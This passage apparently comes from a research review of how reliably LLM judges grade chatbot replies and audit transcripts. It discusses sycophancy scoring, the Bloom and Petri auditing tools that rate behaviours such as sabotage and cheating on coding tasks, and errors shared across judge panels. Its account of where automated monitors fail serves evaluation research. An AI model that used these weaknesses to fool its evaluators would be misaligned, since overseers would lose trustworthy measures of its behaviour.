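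The two columns may not measure the same quality. The judge's verdict came from its score for whether the chatbot refused or complied, not from its sycophancy score. People's scores for refusing and for not flattering were closely related, with a correlation of 0.71, but the judge's were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on the same replies. The judge and the people may therefore have used different definitions of sycophancy, not just disagreed about how much of it each reply contained.

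In a larger test, Keough had four judges score 1,200 replies on a five-level scale with written descriptions for grades 1, 3 and 5 only. Depending on the judge, between 0.8% and 3.3% of sycophancy votes fell on 2 or 4. The scale therefore worked almost like a three-level one, which is another reason to define every level.

In a separate comparison, the Gemini judge and a DeepSeek judge gave the same verdict on 98% of replies under one set of instructions, but their sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.30. Keough takes this as a sign that agreement on verdicts hides disagreement on severity. But more than 99% of all replies under those instructions passed, so two judges could give the same verdict on about 98% of them without agreeing on which ones failed.

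Other 2026 studies that report both simple and graded judgments mostly find a small gap or a reversed one, though none of them concerns violations:

- In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, nine LLM judgments of each criterion had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 for satisfied or not. It was 0.82 when the judges also separated criteria that a design contradicted from those it merely failed to meet.
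- In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges matched people exactly on 89% and 92% of items for two scores and on 67% for a five-level score. Yet the five-level score had the highest kappa of the three, 0.84 with quadratic weights.
- In *RECITE* (2026), a test of rewriting eligibility criteria, a judge's agreement with experts was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4, with quadratic weights, but only 0.29 on a yes/no version.

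The threshold model partly explains the last result. Under that model, a correlation of 0.69 on a graded scale gives a kappa of at most 0.49 when the ratings are converted to yes or no. The kappa of 0.29 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so its difference from 0.49 may be noise.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between a judge and six people on whether chatbot replies broke a given rule, which was within 0.05 of the people's agreement with one another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a kappa of 0.67 for grading clinical risk on four levels. The figures are close, but they come from different tasks, and neither source reports the same judge's agreement on both violation and severity.

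When graded judgments go wrong, it is often in the middle of the scale. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which graded answers from 0 to 3, a person and an LLM judge disagreed mainly about whether partly correct answers deserved a 1 or a 2.

### Audit scores from 1 to 10

Automated auditing tools depend heavily on graded judgments. One model sets up a scenario, another responds to it, and a judge scores the resulting transcript. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool from Anthropic, which scores from 1 to 10 how much a model showed a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage. To check the judge, the team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those from 11 models. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

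This is a better test of grading than the one in *MHSafeEval*, whose experts gave only yes/no verdicts. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours and came from across the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the 0.86 correlation is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The team had also refined its instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, which may partly explain why they did best. The team reports no figure for agreement between people, so we can't compare the 0.86 with human agreement.

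A rank correlation also doesn't measure how strict a grader is, which matters because Bloom's main measure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. The team partly addressed this by sorting scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and people agreed most consistently on the low and high groups, which gives some support to the cut-off of 7. The few wide disagreements involved very technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

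Gupta and colleagues also had judges score 50 transcripts five times each. The Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied considerably. A judge with stable scores doesn't need repeated runs, but its scores can still be wrong.

Petri, Anthropic's other auditing tool, explores a model's behaviour more broadly. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript. *Petri 2.0* does not compare these scores with human scores. It advises reading them mainly as relative values, because their absolute values depend on how many scenarios could provoke each behaviour.

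Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how well three other judges agreed when scoring Petri transcripts from 1 to 10. Ordinal alpha was 0.63 for complying with harmful instructions, 0.69 for cheating on coding tasks and 0.75 for sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked transcripts similarly (correlations of 0.88 to 0.92), but both agreed less with MiniMax M2.5 (0.60 to 0.73). The researchers didn't convert the scores to yes/no judgments or compare them with human scores.

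The same judges scored how realistic each scenario was, with alpha ranging from −0.04 to 0.15. Slater and colleagues attribute the low values to most scores falling in a narrow band. That can lower alpha, but whatever the cause, realism scores with an alpha this low can't reliably distinguish one scenario from another.

### How judges agree by sharing an error

Using judges from several companies helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

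effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when they voted unanimously. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors.

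Shared errors are especially harmful to severity grades because they raise agreement statistics just as real differences between cases do. Suppose true severity contributes a variance of 2 to each judge's grades, a bias shared by all the judges contributes 1, and each judge's own errors contribute 1. Two judges' grades then correlate at 0.75, and the average grade of a large panel is almost perfectly reproducible. But the correlation of that average with true severity can't exceed √(2/3), or about 0.82, however large the panel is.

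One such bias could be toward longer replies. In Keough's sample of 1,200 replies, longer ones got higher sycophancy scores in most categories, with correlations of up to 0.55. Longer replies may contain more flattery, or the judges may be scoring length itself. Agreement among the judges can't show which is true, because they would be expected to agree in either case.

People can share a bias too, but comparing their scores with those of model judges at least shows where the two groups differ. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models score the same 150 items, including moral choices and toxic text. Each group's average scores were highly reliable, but the two groups agreed less with each other than these reliabilities might suggest. They agreed most when scoring from 0 to 5 and least when scoring from 0 to 10, although raters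 could use fractions on both scales.

To find errors that the judges share, people have to grade a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree, in addition to reviewing the cases on which they disagree. Reviewing only the disagreements would save human effort, but it would have missed all three of Owiredu-Ashley's L6 runs, because the judges gave every one of them the same wrong grade.
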